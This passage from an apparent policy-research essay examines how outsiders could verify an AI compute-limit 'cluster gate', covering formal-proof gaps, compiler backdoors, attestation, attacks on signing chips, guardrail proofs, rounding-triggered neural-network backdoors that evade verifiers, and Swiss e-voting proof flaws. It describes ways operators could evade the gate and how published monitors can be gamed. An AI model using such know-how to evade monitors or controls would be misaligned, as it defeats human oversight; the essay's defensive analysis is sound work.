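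It did find a fault in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes, but it calculated the sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. For *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which becomes 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and let the program read far more data into them. A 156-byte file with a false size in its header could trigger the fault, which was present in every version of Lean up to then.

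The agent also crashed lean-zip's archive parser, which reads those headers and has no theorems proved about it. The parser tried to reserve several exabytes of memory because a file's header gave that as the file's size. The theorem above could not have prevented this, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can send the parser any file.

The cluster gate would fail if its counter wrapped round to zero. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations as one of its thresholds for training, but a 64-bit counter cannot go above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If *L* were 10²⁵, the counter would wrap more than 500,000 times before a job reached the limit, and the gate would never stop any job. A proof about the compiled program would reveal this fault, but one that treats *u(j)* as a whole number of unlimited size would not.

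### Code that departed from its model

Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, has described a fault in code that was supposed to follow a proved design. Monad accepts transactions before computing the latest balances, so it must ensure that each sender can still pay the fee. In July 2025 the company proved in Rocq that a scheme of reserved balances guarantees this.

The proof work exposed mistakes in the design before anyone wrote the code. An early draft checked only the sender's balance at the end of a transaction, although a transaction from one user can empty another user's account. But the proof covered a model, and the programmers who then wrote the check did not prove that their code matched that model.

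Meanwhile, colleagues working on a separate copy of the code had changed how it read balances. Monad runs transactions in parallel and repeats any that relied on outdated information. To save time, the new version repeated a transaction only if the balance had fallen too low, unless the code requested the exact amount. The reserve check needed the exact amount but did not request it. One machine on Monad's test network crashed when a transaction could not pay its fee. Category Labs fixed the fault well before the public launch and later proved that the function matches the model. It believes an earlier proof would have caught the bug.

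The simple proof for the cluster gate also assumes that the gate handles one request at a time. Suppose *L* is 100 and an unlicensed job running on two chips has used 90 operations. Both chips request a batch of 8 at the same moment. If the gate reads the count twice before updating it, it calculates 90 + 8 = 98 for each chip and approves both batches, so the job ends with 106. Large training jobs run on thousands of chips at once, so this would happen frequently unless the designers prevented it.

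Claude Opus 4.8 did not find the bug when Category Labs repeatedly asked it to review the faulty code. It found the bug after the company supplied a formal specification of the function and explicitly asked for a counterexample. Although this is a single case, it suggests that a published specification can help outsiders who can read the operator's code find faults in it, even if the operator has proved nothing about the code.

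### Proofs about compiled code

Even code that matches its model can go wrong when a compiler translates it. In C++, a compiler may assume that a program never writes past the end of an array. Category Labs illustrates this with a program that used two neighbouring arrays of eight numbers each. The program stored 123 at the start of the second array, then set nine numbers to zero, beginning at the start of the first. The ninth zero overwrote the 123, but the program still returned 123 when it looked up that number, because the compiler had assumed that the ninth write could not reach the second array. The company's proof of its C++ code exposed an error of this kind that Claude had missed when reviewing the function containing it.

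One remedy is to prove properties of the machine instructions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest attempt so far, a collaboration with the start-up Theorem that covered 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project was already fuzzing these libraries, and Anthropic turned the existing tests into formal statements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude proved for 239 tests that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks.

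OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes formal proofs about existing software that total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 for each instruction. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, could overflow a block of memory. Tolmach and Klaus describe a similar but smaller success, in which an Anthropic engineer had an AI formalise one code library and obtained 16 sets of fixes. They caution that finding bugs in this way does not settle whether the remaining code is correct.

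The guarantees apply only to the tested entry points, and they assume a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different version of the standard C library. The property is also modest, since a cluster gate that approved every job would never crash and so could pass a proof of this kind.

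Verification is much harder on an ordinary computer. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives the example of a function that compares two pieces of text. The function takes 14 instructions in a simple library on RISC-V, but 316 in the version that the usual Linux library uses on the x86 processor of Zellic, a security firm. Zellic and its partner V12 have proved a security property for complete runs of one x86 program, assuming a specific processor and no outside interference. Their theorem allows the program to crash while starting up. For a gate that approves jobs on AI chips, such a crash would be harmless only if the chips could not run jobs without that approval.

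Google researchers have also proved security properties of compiled code from Signal, the encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted definitions. A reader has to understand only the definitions, but they are as long as a thick book. The proofs do not cover how Signal generates its keys, and a weak key would defeat the encryption however well the rest of the code worked.

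EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes how researchers put two old bugs back into the program to check that their theorems were strong enough. They could then prove that each bug violated one of the theorems. Outsiders could ask an operator to run the same test. If the proof still went through with the licence check removed from the gate, the rule would be too weak.

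### Where to look in an enforcement system

If the checker is sound, any fault in verified software must lie outside the proof, and in the studies these faults were concentrated in a small part of what the proof doesn't cover. Fonseca and colleagues found that most of the mistaken assumptions concerned the boundary between verified and unverified code, not the huge operating system below it. They built a testing tool for that boundary that could detect 13 of their 16 bugs.

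The logic of a verified gate will therefore probably hold. Outsiders should expect faults in the code that reads licences, the counter, the handling of simultaneous or repeated messages, and recovery from a power cut. If the gate restores an old count from disk, for example, a customer who can make it crash can run operations that are not counted. An operator should publish this unproved code as well as the proof, and keep it short enough for rivals to read and test.

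A more ambitious system would have many more places where false information could enter the proved part. Dalrymple's original plan calls for a policy that acts on the whole world, so every sensor, instrument and human report that feeds it would be one of those places.

Nearly all the faults described here were honest mistakes. An operator who wanted a secret way around the gate would have good reason to put it in the same places, where no proof would expose it and it would look like an accident. For example, if outsiders found that the gate reset its counter whenever a job's owner re-sent a message, they could not tell from the code whether the operator had intended this.

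### Faults that nobody has found

The record probably makes verified software look better than it is in some ways, because builders choose what to verify. They tend to pick small programs with a clear purpose, or write the program and its proof together, as the seL4 team did. The 123 libraries are likewise the ones for which Claude succeeded. Anthropic is also publishing formal statements for programs it could not prove, so others will be able to see some of the failures. The compiler study is more informative because Yang and colleagues tested verified and ordinary compilers on the same kind of random programs.

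A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because an attacker does not choose files at random and needs only one that works. In 105.8 million runs, lean-zip had no memory error in its own code. If those runs were independent random trials, they would give 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 35 million causes such an error, by the usual estimate of 3 divided by the number of runs.

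Category Labs passes on a method from ecology for estimating how many bugs remain. If two teams search separately and find *n*₁ and *n*₂ bugs, of which *m* are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose one team finds 20 bugs in the gate, another finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 60 (20 × 15 ÷ 5), and the teams have found 30 different bugs, so about 30 remain. This method assumes that the searches are independent. If both teams used the same AI model, they might have 12 bugs in common. The estimated total would then be 25, and only 2 bugs would appear to remain, but that estimate would be too low because both teams had missed the same bugs. Rival states using their own tools would produce a better estimate if they shared their lists, but a state that has found a way around the gate may prefer to keep it secret and use it.

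Older successes may also be a poor guide to newer systems. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that seL4 and CompCert went through extensive peer review and that other researchers built on them, so many people had reason to examine what their theorems meant. Both still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, and reviewers cannot give each new system nearly as much attention. Many of the proofs from 2026 are only weeks old, so attackers have hardly begun to test them.

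## Experiments on matching the running program to the proven one

An operator could publish a flawless gate with a valid proof and then run a different program. To rule this out, an outsider has to check that the compiled file came from the published source code, that the machine loaded that file, and that the gate on that machine decided whether each job ran. Ammann says zero-knowledge proofs, supply-chain security and confidential computing (chips that shield a program from the machine's owner) can help, though all three fields need more work before they fit the problem.

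### From source code to program file

Hardly anyone reads machine code, so an outsider who has read the gate's source has to trust the compiler that translated it. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson explained how a compiler can add a backdoor that appears in no source code anywhere.

Thompson's example was a login program that accepted a secret password, but the trick would work on the gate too. The operator first changes its compiler so that, whenever it compiles the gate, it adds an instruction to approve any job carrying a secret number. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this change. The operator therefore makes a second change, so that the compiler recognises its own source code and inserts both changes whenever it compiles itself. The operator compiles this version once and then deletes both changes from the source. From then on, neither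 the gate's source nor the compiler's source contains any sign of the backdoor, but the compiled compiler still adds it to every new gate and inserts both changes into every new compiler.

A proof about the gate's machine code would avoid the problem, because it covers the compiler's output. If the proof covers only the source, outsiders can use diverse double-compiling, a test that David Wheeler published in 2005. Let *S* be the compiler's source code and *A* the operator's compiled copy, which the operator says it made by compiling *S* with *A* itself. The outsider needs a second, unrelated compiler *T*.

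1. Compile *S* with *T*. The result, *B*, contains different machine code from *A*, because *T* translates in its own way, but *B* should behave exactly as *S* prescribes.
2. Compile *S* again, this time with *B*. Call the result *C*.
3. Compare *C* with *A*, byte by byte.

If *A* has not been tampered with, *A* and *B* behave alike, so they compile the same source into the same file and *C* is identical to *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's trick and *T* does not, *C* lacks the trick and differs from *A*. *T* can have many faults, as long as it compiles *S* correctly and contains no trick aimed at *S*. A rival state could use a slow compiler written just for this test. Wheeler later applied the test to GCC, a widely used compiler, and showed that the test exposed a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

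The comparison works only if compiling the same source always produces the same file, and ordinary compilation often doesn't ensure this. The file may contain the time of compilation or the name of a folder on the programmer's computer, and its parts may be in whatever order the disk listed them. A reproducible build removes these differences by fixing the recorded time, the folder names and the order. Debian, a large Linux distribution, now builds most of its packages this way. The volunteers who compiled the Riemann proof and all got the same exported file relied on the same principle.

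With a reproducible build, any outsider can compile the gate on their own computer and compare the result with the operator's file. A dishonest operator would have to corrupt the compiler of every outsider who tries this, because a single mismatch would expose the deception. The operator supplies only the source code and build instructions for the check, so outsiders can verify this link more independently than any other.

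### From the file to the machine

The outsider now knows exactly which file ought to be running. Remote attestation is a way for a chip to report which one is. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the steps:

1. The machine loads the program into an enclave, an isolated area that other software on the machine cannot read or change. While loading the program, it computes a hash, a short number that changes if anybody alters the program. This number, *m*, is the measurement.
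2. The program receives an input *x* and produces a result *r*. It then requests an attestation document that contains *m* and a second hash, *d*, computed from *x* and *r*.
3. The platform signs the document with a key that the program's owner cannot read, and which the chip's maker or the cloud company has certified.
4. The outsider checks that the signature leads back to the maker, that *m* equals the hash of the outsider's own build, and that *d* matches the input and result the outsider has seen.

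The last step requires a reproducible build first, because without one the outsider has only the operator's word that *m* is right. The outsider must also trust whoever controls the certified keys, because that party can sign a statement that a program is running when it isn't.

Programs change, so the outsider also needs to know which measurements are legitimate. A public log solves this if the operator enters each version's measurement before running that version, and if the log is append-only, so that nobody can remove or alter an old entry without readers noticing. Readers have to compare their copies of the log, because the operator could otherwise show a rival state a separate log listing a version made only for that state.

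### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has run a system of this kind since 2024. When a request is too hard for the AI model on a user's phone, the phone sends it to a server, and Apple promises that nobody else can read it, including Apple's own staff. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the phone checks this promise before sending anything. Each server presents an attested measurement of its software. The phone looks for that measurement in a public log and encrypts the request only for servers whose software is listed. A server running unlisted software might receive the request but could not decrypt it, so the user is protected in advance rather than told about a breach afterwards.

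Outsiders can download the compiled software and compare it with the log. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if an update has reached users. People may therefore depend on a version for almost three months before researchers can inspect it. A large training run could start and finish in that time, so outsiders should insist on seeing each version of the cluster gate's software before it is used. Apple publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so researchers cannot rebuild the whole system and have to study much of it as machine code.

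Attackers might also tamper with the servers. Apple photographs the components at high resolution during manufacture, seals each server and fits a switch that detects whether it has been opened. Several teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple has also hired an independent auditor to examine its controls over this process.

The design also makes it hard to single out one user. A relay run by a different company hides the phone's internet address, and the phone proves its right to use the service with a single-use credential that does not reveal who holds it. If licences used the same kind of credential, the cluster gate could confirm that a job has a valid licence without learning whose job it is. This would make it harder for the gate to refuse a rival's licensed jobs while obeying the published rule.

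The user still trusts Apple at nearly every step. Apple designed the chip, signs the software, keeps the log and wrote the phone's checking code. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review of the announcement, praises the design but warns that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because "Apple effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple says outsiders can use statistics to detect whether its load balancer, which assigns requests to servers, is steering particular requests to a compromised server. Trail of Bits replies that an attacker who controlled both the balancer and a server could probably fake those statistics.

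In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to machines it does not own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers at Google with Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and a Google security chip. For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two independent makers, so a forger would need to defeat or recruit both. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. It also requires that outsiders be able to inspect all the software on these machines, instead of relying on the enclave to contain it. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports a talk that month in which Apple's head of security, Ivan Krstić, ranked cloud AI systems on four levels. Only the top level includes defences against tampering in the hardware supply chain.

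Splitting the hardware among several makers is an improvement, but phones still accept only software that Apple has approved. That suits a customer who already trusts Apple with the phone. A rival state could not accept this arrangement from a cluster operator and would want to run its own checking program on its own computers.

Publication has also helped to find flaws. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports that a researcher received $150,000 for finding a flaw that let him divert data about AI requests from a server. Attestation can correctly identify a program that still has a security flaw.

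### Attacks on the chip that signs

Attestation fails if somebody extracts the signing key from the chip, because they can then produce a valid-looking attestation for a program that never ran. Physical attacks published in 2025 and 2026 extracted keys from common server chips. In several of them, academic researchers put a cheap device between the processor and its memory and recorded the traffic. The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so a patient observer can recognise repeated values and deduce secrets from them.

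Intel and AMD replied that they did not design these protections to withstand such attacks, because the attacker needs physical access to the machine. That is a fair answer for a bank that rents servers and worries about hackers or a curious administrator. It does not help outsiders who distrust the operator of an AI enforcement system, because the operator has that access.

Apple does defend against skilled attackers with physical access. Part of its defence is to ensure that one compromised server can decrypt only a small share of requests and that the attacker cannot choose whose. This works for privacy but would work badly for a gate, since an operator could start a forbidden training run with a single forged approval. Outsiders would therefore need seals and inspections that make it hard to open any machine in the cluster unnoticed.

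### Proof that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues tested attestation on a problem close to AI enforcement. A developer offers an AI agent to the public and says it is running a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and outputs. Users cannot see whether the guardrail is running, and the developer does not want to reveal how the agent works.

In Jin and colleagues' design, the enclave loads a public program containing the guardrail and measures it. Only after that, the enclave takes in the developer's private agent as a secret input, and every message to or from the agent must pass through the public program. Each response can carry a signed document that binds it to the measured code. Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud and ran it as a bot on the messaging service Telegram.

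They then tried to cheat the check by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 attempts, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. The check caught every attempt. Running inside the enclave added 25% to 38% to the time each task took, or 34% on average by their account. Producing a signed document took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with about $0.01 for a typical machine that can run the agent without an enclave. The difference is mainly because the enclave has to hold an entire operating system in memory.

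Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising such a proof as a proof of safety. One of their guardrails, a model called Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test. Developers can also practise against a public guardrail until they find wording that gets past it. A dishonest developer could, for example, run a financial news bot that misleads its readers and still presents a valid proof each time.

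A further gap in the experiment is that the guardrail model ran outside the enclave. The public program sent each message to an outside company's server and received a verdict, so the signed document covered the code that requested the verdict but not the model that produced it. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

The private agent is another weak point, because the enclave does not measure it. If the agent could run commands inside the enclave, it could switch the guardrail off. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers supply only text instructions. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, points out a similar gap in agents that acquire new tools while they work. The program file doesn't change, so neither does its measurement, even though the agent can now do things that nobody approved. Zhou proposes a certificate that contains a hash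 of the full tool list and becomes invalid when the list changes. Checking the certificate takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

Clever wording does not affect a gate that counts operations, so the operator can publish it without weakening it. An AI monitor that reads researchers' plans for signs of a forbidden project is more like Llama Guard. Publishing it would let outsiders trust it, but would also make it less effective by giving evaders unlimited practice against it.

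### Checking the answers instead of the machine

Outsiders could avoid trusting the chip if they had some way to check the results themselves. The simplest is to repeat the computation. In Zhou's version, an agent records its inputs, and a checker later runs the declared model on a sample of them and looks for differences. Suppose a share ε of the answers came from a different program and the checker repeats *n* answers chosen at random. The chance that the checker catches none of the false ones is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If this chance is to be at least α, then

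ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*).

With α at 5% and *n* at 100, ε is about 3%, so an operator could fake 3% of its answers and have a one-in-twenty chance of passing 100 checks. That may be good enough for a company checking that it gets the model it pays for, but it is much too weak for the cluster, where one false approval can release a whole training run.

AI models also do not always give the same answer to the same input. Zhou made 15,120 comparisons with nine models from seven providers and found that their repeatability varied by a factor of 5.8. A checker must therefore tolerate normal variation, and an operator could hide small changes within that tolerance. When agents pass work to one another, one agent that nobody can check breaks the verification of everything after it.

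#### Commitments to a secret rule

An authority may have reasons to keep its rules secret. A licensing authority, for instance, might fear that developers would tailor their applications to published criteria. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Kroll, Huey and colleagues, explains how such an authority can still show that it applies one rule to everybody. Before deciding any case, the authority publishes a commitment, which is a number computed from the rule and a random value. The number reveals nothing about the rule, but the authority cannot later claim that it was computed from a different one. With each decision, the authority supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the decision follows from the committed rule and the facts of the case.

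A company that the authority has refused can check this proof and be sure that nobody invented a special rule for it. If the decision is partly random, as in a visa lottery, the authority must also commit to the source of its random numbers, or it could repeat the draw until its favourites won.

The method shows that a rule is applied consistently, but the rule itself may be bad. For example, the committed rule could refuse every company from a certain country. The proof also relies on the facts as the authority recorded them, so a false entry in an application leads to a wrong decision with a valid proof.

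#### Proofs that a model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a particular AI model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model. This needs a way to check a long computation without repeating it. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, gives a simple example. Suppose the operator claims that multiplying two tables of numbers *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, gives *C*. The outsider picks a random column of *n* numbers, *r*, and tests whether

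*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

This takes about 3*n*² multiplications, whereas the usual way of computing *AB* takes *n*³. If *n* is 10,000, the check takes 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. If *C* is wrong, at least one row of *AB* − *C* contains a nonzero number, and the test misses the error only if that row multiplied by *r* gives zero. When the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p* and each entry of *r* is equally likely to be any of the *p* values, this happens with probability 1/*p*. This is because, once the other entries of *r* are fixed, only one value of the entry that multiplies the nonzero number makes the result zero. The risk is negligible if *p* is large enough.

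Systems for proving model inference combine such checks with cryptography that hides the model's weights. The proofs take little computation to check but a lot to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Jin and colleagues chose attestation partly because they considered the computation for zero-knowledge proofs prohibitive.

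A proof for the cluster gate, which adds and compares numbers and checks signatures, would take far less computation. It also wouldn't depend on a chip maker, so the operator could not forge it by opening a server. The proof would show that the approval follows from the rule and the recorded numbers, but the operator could still record a false count.

#### Models that prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model to supply evidence for each answer, so that it hardly matters which model produced the answer. A person writes a verifier, an ordinary program that questions the model and then accepts or rejects its answer. The verifier is sound if, for every input, it rejects a wrong answer with high probability, even if the model has unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code. The model is useful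 if it can usually get its correct answers accepted.

The test task was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6. As evidence, the model supplies 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier confirms this equation and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

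A small model with 6.3 million parameters learned to give the right answer 99.8% of the time, but without proof. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it proved 60.3% of its answers to a verifier, which rejected any answer the model failed to prove. Practice with the verifier's feedback raised the share of proven answers to 78.3%. When the training examples also included intermediate steps of the calculation, the model proved 96% of its answers, though it was right slightly less often than before, 98.6% of the time.

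An outsider with such a verifier does not need attestation for the answers it covers. Licences already work this way, because anyone can check the authority's signature without knowing which program presented the licence. But writing a verifier requires a definition of the right answer, which Amit and colleagues assume throughout, and nobody has such a definition for whether a research plan is dangerous. The method also checks only the answers it is given, so it can't confirm that no unlicensed job ran last night, which depends on everything that happened on the cluster.

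### Neural networks and rounded numbers

When an enforcement system includes a neural network, even the right program on a chip no one has tampered with may behave differently from the network in the proof. Mathematicians describe a network with real numbers, but chips round after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In a common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. A chip that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gets 0, while one that subtracts 2⁵³ before adding 1 gets 1.

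Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to build backdoors. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a few artificial neurons, one of which computes a sum like the one above. Depending on the result, the network either works normally and classifies 98.11% of test images correctly, or fails and classifies only 0.11% correctly. One backdoored network failed on a graphics chip when it processed images one at a time, but worked normally on the same kind of chip, with the same software library, when it processed ten at a time.

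The researchers then tested the altered networks with eight verifiers in ten configurations. These verifiers try to prove that no small change to an image can change the network's answer. All ten configurations found the easiest backdoor, but only four found one of middling difficulty, and none found the backdoor that reacts to the number format or the one that reacts to a rare order of addition. Szász and colleagues attribute the four detections to luck, because they had proved that the methods give no guarantee in such cases. The rare order of addition did not occur in any of the eight environments they tried, but a proof is supposed to cover rare cases too.

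The verifiers analyzed the ideal network, and using more precise numbers in the analysis would not help, because the deployed network would still round. Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they recommend machines that always perform the steps in the same order, and proofs that follow that order and its rounding exactly. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps the rounding error within a known bound.

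Outsiders would therefore need attestation to cover the numerical software, the type of chip and the way the system groups requests, as well as the network. Grouping is the hardest to control because it may depend on traffic. An operator that had planted a backdoor of this kind might trigger it from outside the enclave by sending requests one at a time. The cluster gate avoids the problem if it uses only whole numbers and its counters are large enough.

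### The cluster gate and a second system

Outsiders can use reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling to establish which file the proven source code produces, without trusting the operator. To check that the cluster's machines run that file, they have to rely on the chip makers and on seals that the operator cannot break unnoticed. Each approval can carry a signed document or a zero-knowledge proof that ties it to the gate's rule.

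None of these methods rules out that something else is also running. The operator could put a gate running the proven program in front of half the cluster, publish perfect records for it, and send its own training jobs to the other half over a cable that the gate does not control.

Cryptographic keys can narrow this opening. Apple's phones encrypt each request so that only a server with listed software can read it, and a second program at the data centre cannot. Companies could encrypt their job descriptions for the attested gate in the same way, to keep trade secrets from the operator's other software. The same idea can protect the gate's decisions if each AI chip accepts work only with an approval signed by the gate's key. The chips would then refuse any jobs that a second program sent them. This requires changes to the chips, as in the design by Petrie and colleagues. An operator that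 could extract the gate's key could also sign approvals for any job.

Outsiders can also compare the gate's records with the most computation the hardware could have done. Suppose the cluster has 10,000 chips that each perform up to 10¹⁵ operations per second. In one day they can perform 8.64 × 10²³ operations. If the gate's records for that day add up to 6 × 10²³, the remaining 2.64 × 10²³ may be idle time or a hidden job. A hidden training run that used all of a gap this size every day would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 38 days. To rule this out, the outsiders would need trustworthy meters that record idle time as well as work.

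Even perfect meters cover only the chips outsiders know about. Apple's ledger lists the Google machines that belong to its service, but not Google's other machines. An operator that secretly bought another 10,000 chips could follow the rules on every registered machine and train on the unregistered chips. Those chips would produce no attestation for outsiders to check, so outsiders would have to find them through sales records, visits to buildings or electricity use.

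The same difficulty arises when an enforcement system monitors other people's data centres, and no register of chips can solve it there. Even if the system's proven program reports only that a site has broken the rule, the operator who receives the report can sabotage the site, blackmail its owner or warn a friend who runs it, using people and ordinary software that were never part of the proof.

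## Equipment that rival parties must both trust

Outsiders who want to know what happens on a cluster have to rely on machines in the operator's building. Voters and arms inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades, and rival states would face it too if chips enforced limits on AI.

### A voting system with a published proof

Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, supplies an internet voting system to some Swiss cantons (states). In 2018 it proposed a new version, built by the Spanish company Scytl, for use by entire cantonal electorates. Swiss rules required that auditors be able to detect manipulated votes as long as at least one server component followed the protocol, and that the public be able to read the source code. Scytl wrote a formal security proof, which Swiss Post published on its website.

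In this system, voters' devices encrypt the votes. Four servers in turn then shuffle and re-encrypt the votes before anyone decrypts them, so that nobody can tell who cast which vote. A dishonest server could replace votes while shuffling, so each server must supply a zero-knowledge proof that the votes it passed on are the ones it received.

Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n’est pas une preuve*, showed how a server could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed. The weakness lay in the commitments, the numbers with which a server fixes its choices before it answers a challenge. In simplified form, there are two public numbers *H* and *G*. A server commits to a value *a* by choosing a random *r* and publishing

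*H*ʳ × *G*ᵃ,

calculated modulo a large prime. Later it should be able to reveal only *a*. But suppose the server knows a number *e* for which *G* = *H*ᵉ. The commitment is then *H* to the power *r* + *ea*, and the server can pretend that it committed to *b* by giving *r* + *e*(*a* − *b*) as its random number. If *e* is 5, *a* is 2 and *r* is 7, the exponent is 17. The server can claim that *a* was 3 and *r* was 2, because 2 + 5 × 3 is also 17.

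The published code chose each of these public numbers by raising a fixed number to a random power, so every server computed secrets that it was not supposed to know. Security depended on the program erasing them. Lewis and colleagues released forged proofs that passed verification. An attacker would have needed control of a server, plus either information from voters' devices or a convenient numbering of the candidates, but no auditor could have detected the fraud afterwards.

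Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to suspect a mistake in Scytl's proof. The proof assumed that the shuffle was sound, based on an informal reading of earlier work by the cryptographers Bayer and Groth. That work assumes nobody knows *e*, but Scytl's model left out how the servers choose *H* and *G*. The remedy is to derive *H* and *G* by a public calculation that every auditor can repeat.

Two weeks later, Lewis, Pereira and Teague reported in *How not to prove your election outcome* (2019) that a server could also forge the proof that it had decrypted votes correctly. In a proof of this kind, the prover has to answer a challenge it could not foresee when it committed to its claim. Swiss Post's system let the prover compute the challenge by hashing its own messages, which is safe only if the hash covers the whole claim. The code left part of the claim out of the hash, so a cheating server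 could compute the challenge first and then choose a claim to fit it.

In a longer paper also called *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues noted that Scytl's security report analysed a different decryption proof from the one in the system. The proof in the report appeared to be correct, but outsiders who checked it would have learned nothing about the program that was going to count the votes. One of the weaknesses they describe was also present in an older version of the system, which four cantons had used since 2016.

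### The rules and the system since then

The Federal Chancellery, the Swiss government's staff office, licenses internet voting. According to its *Media releases*, it announced the shuffling flaw on 12 March 2019 and said on 29 March that Swiss Post's system would not be available for the May vote. In June, the government gave up its plan to make internet voting a regular channel. Swiss Post and the canton of Geneva, which ran the only other system, withdrew, and Switzerland had no internet voting until June 2023.

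New rules took effect in July 2022. The Federal Chancellery's explanatory report, *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights*, acknowledges that the earlier certification had missed serious flaws that were found after the source code was made public. The Chancellery now commissions most examinations itself. The ordinance issued by the Federal Chancellery (2022) also requires the cantons to publish evidence that the compiled programs came from the published code, which addresses the mismatch between proven and running software.

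According to the explanatory report, voters must still trust that the canton generated and printed their voting papers correctly, and that at least one of four server components works as it should. For a voter who doubts this, the Federal Chancellery writes, a successful check has "no or only limited meaning".

That assumption would be much easier to accept if four rival states each ran one of the four components on their own machines, because each state would then need to trust only itself. Swiss law contains a modest version of this idea, requiring a canton to operate at least one component instead of leaving them all to a private company. Inside IT's *E-Voting* (2026) reports that the telecoms company Swisscom will run part of Swiss Post's system from 2028. A second operator may help against hackers or a corrupt employee, but it does little for someone who distrusts the Swiss state, which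 owns Swiss Post and most of Swisscom.

Swiss Post invites hackers to attack its e-voting system every year. In 2026 they reported six weaknesses and earned 38,000 francs, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026). None was critical, though Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions one high-risk issue.

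Five cantons offered internet voting on 29 November 2026. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports that in Neuchâtel, which was using it for the first time since 2019, 9,755 of 19,115 registered people voted online. Graubünden plans to extend access to about 66% of its voters in February 2027.

Basel-Stadt has suspended its e-voting trials because in March it could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes. The fault was in the USB sticks needed to open the electronic ballot box, and Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* reports that Swiss Post's system was not involved. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) adds that every key failed. Nobody seems to have cheated, and a proof that the system counts votes honestly could not have recovered these votes. Companies that depend on a cluster gate would likewise need promises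 about both honesty and recovery from lost keys.

### How many voters check

Auditors can check the shuffling and the count, but only voters can check that their own devices sent the right vote. A Swiss voter receives a sheet by post with a secret code for each possible answer. After the device sends the encrypted vote, the servers compute the matching codes and return them to the voter's screen. If malware has changed a yes to a no, the code on the screen will differ from the sheet's code for yes. The check works only if the voter compares the codes, and the Federal Chancellery suggests further research on how many people do.

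Internet voters in Estonia can use an app to confirm that their vote reached the election server. *I-voting*, a publication by the country's Information System Authority (RIA), reports that nearly 10% of them did so in the 2024 European Parliament election, the highest share so far.

Noticing an error on a printed ballot can be hard. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard and colleagues (2020) had 241 people vote in a realistic polling place, using real voting machines that the researchers had altered to print an error on every paper ballot. Without prompting, 40% of participants looked over the printout and only 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Spoken reminders and a written list of the candidates to vote for raised both rates considerably.

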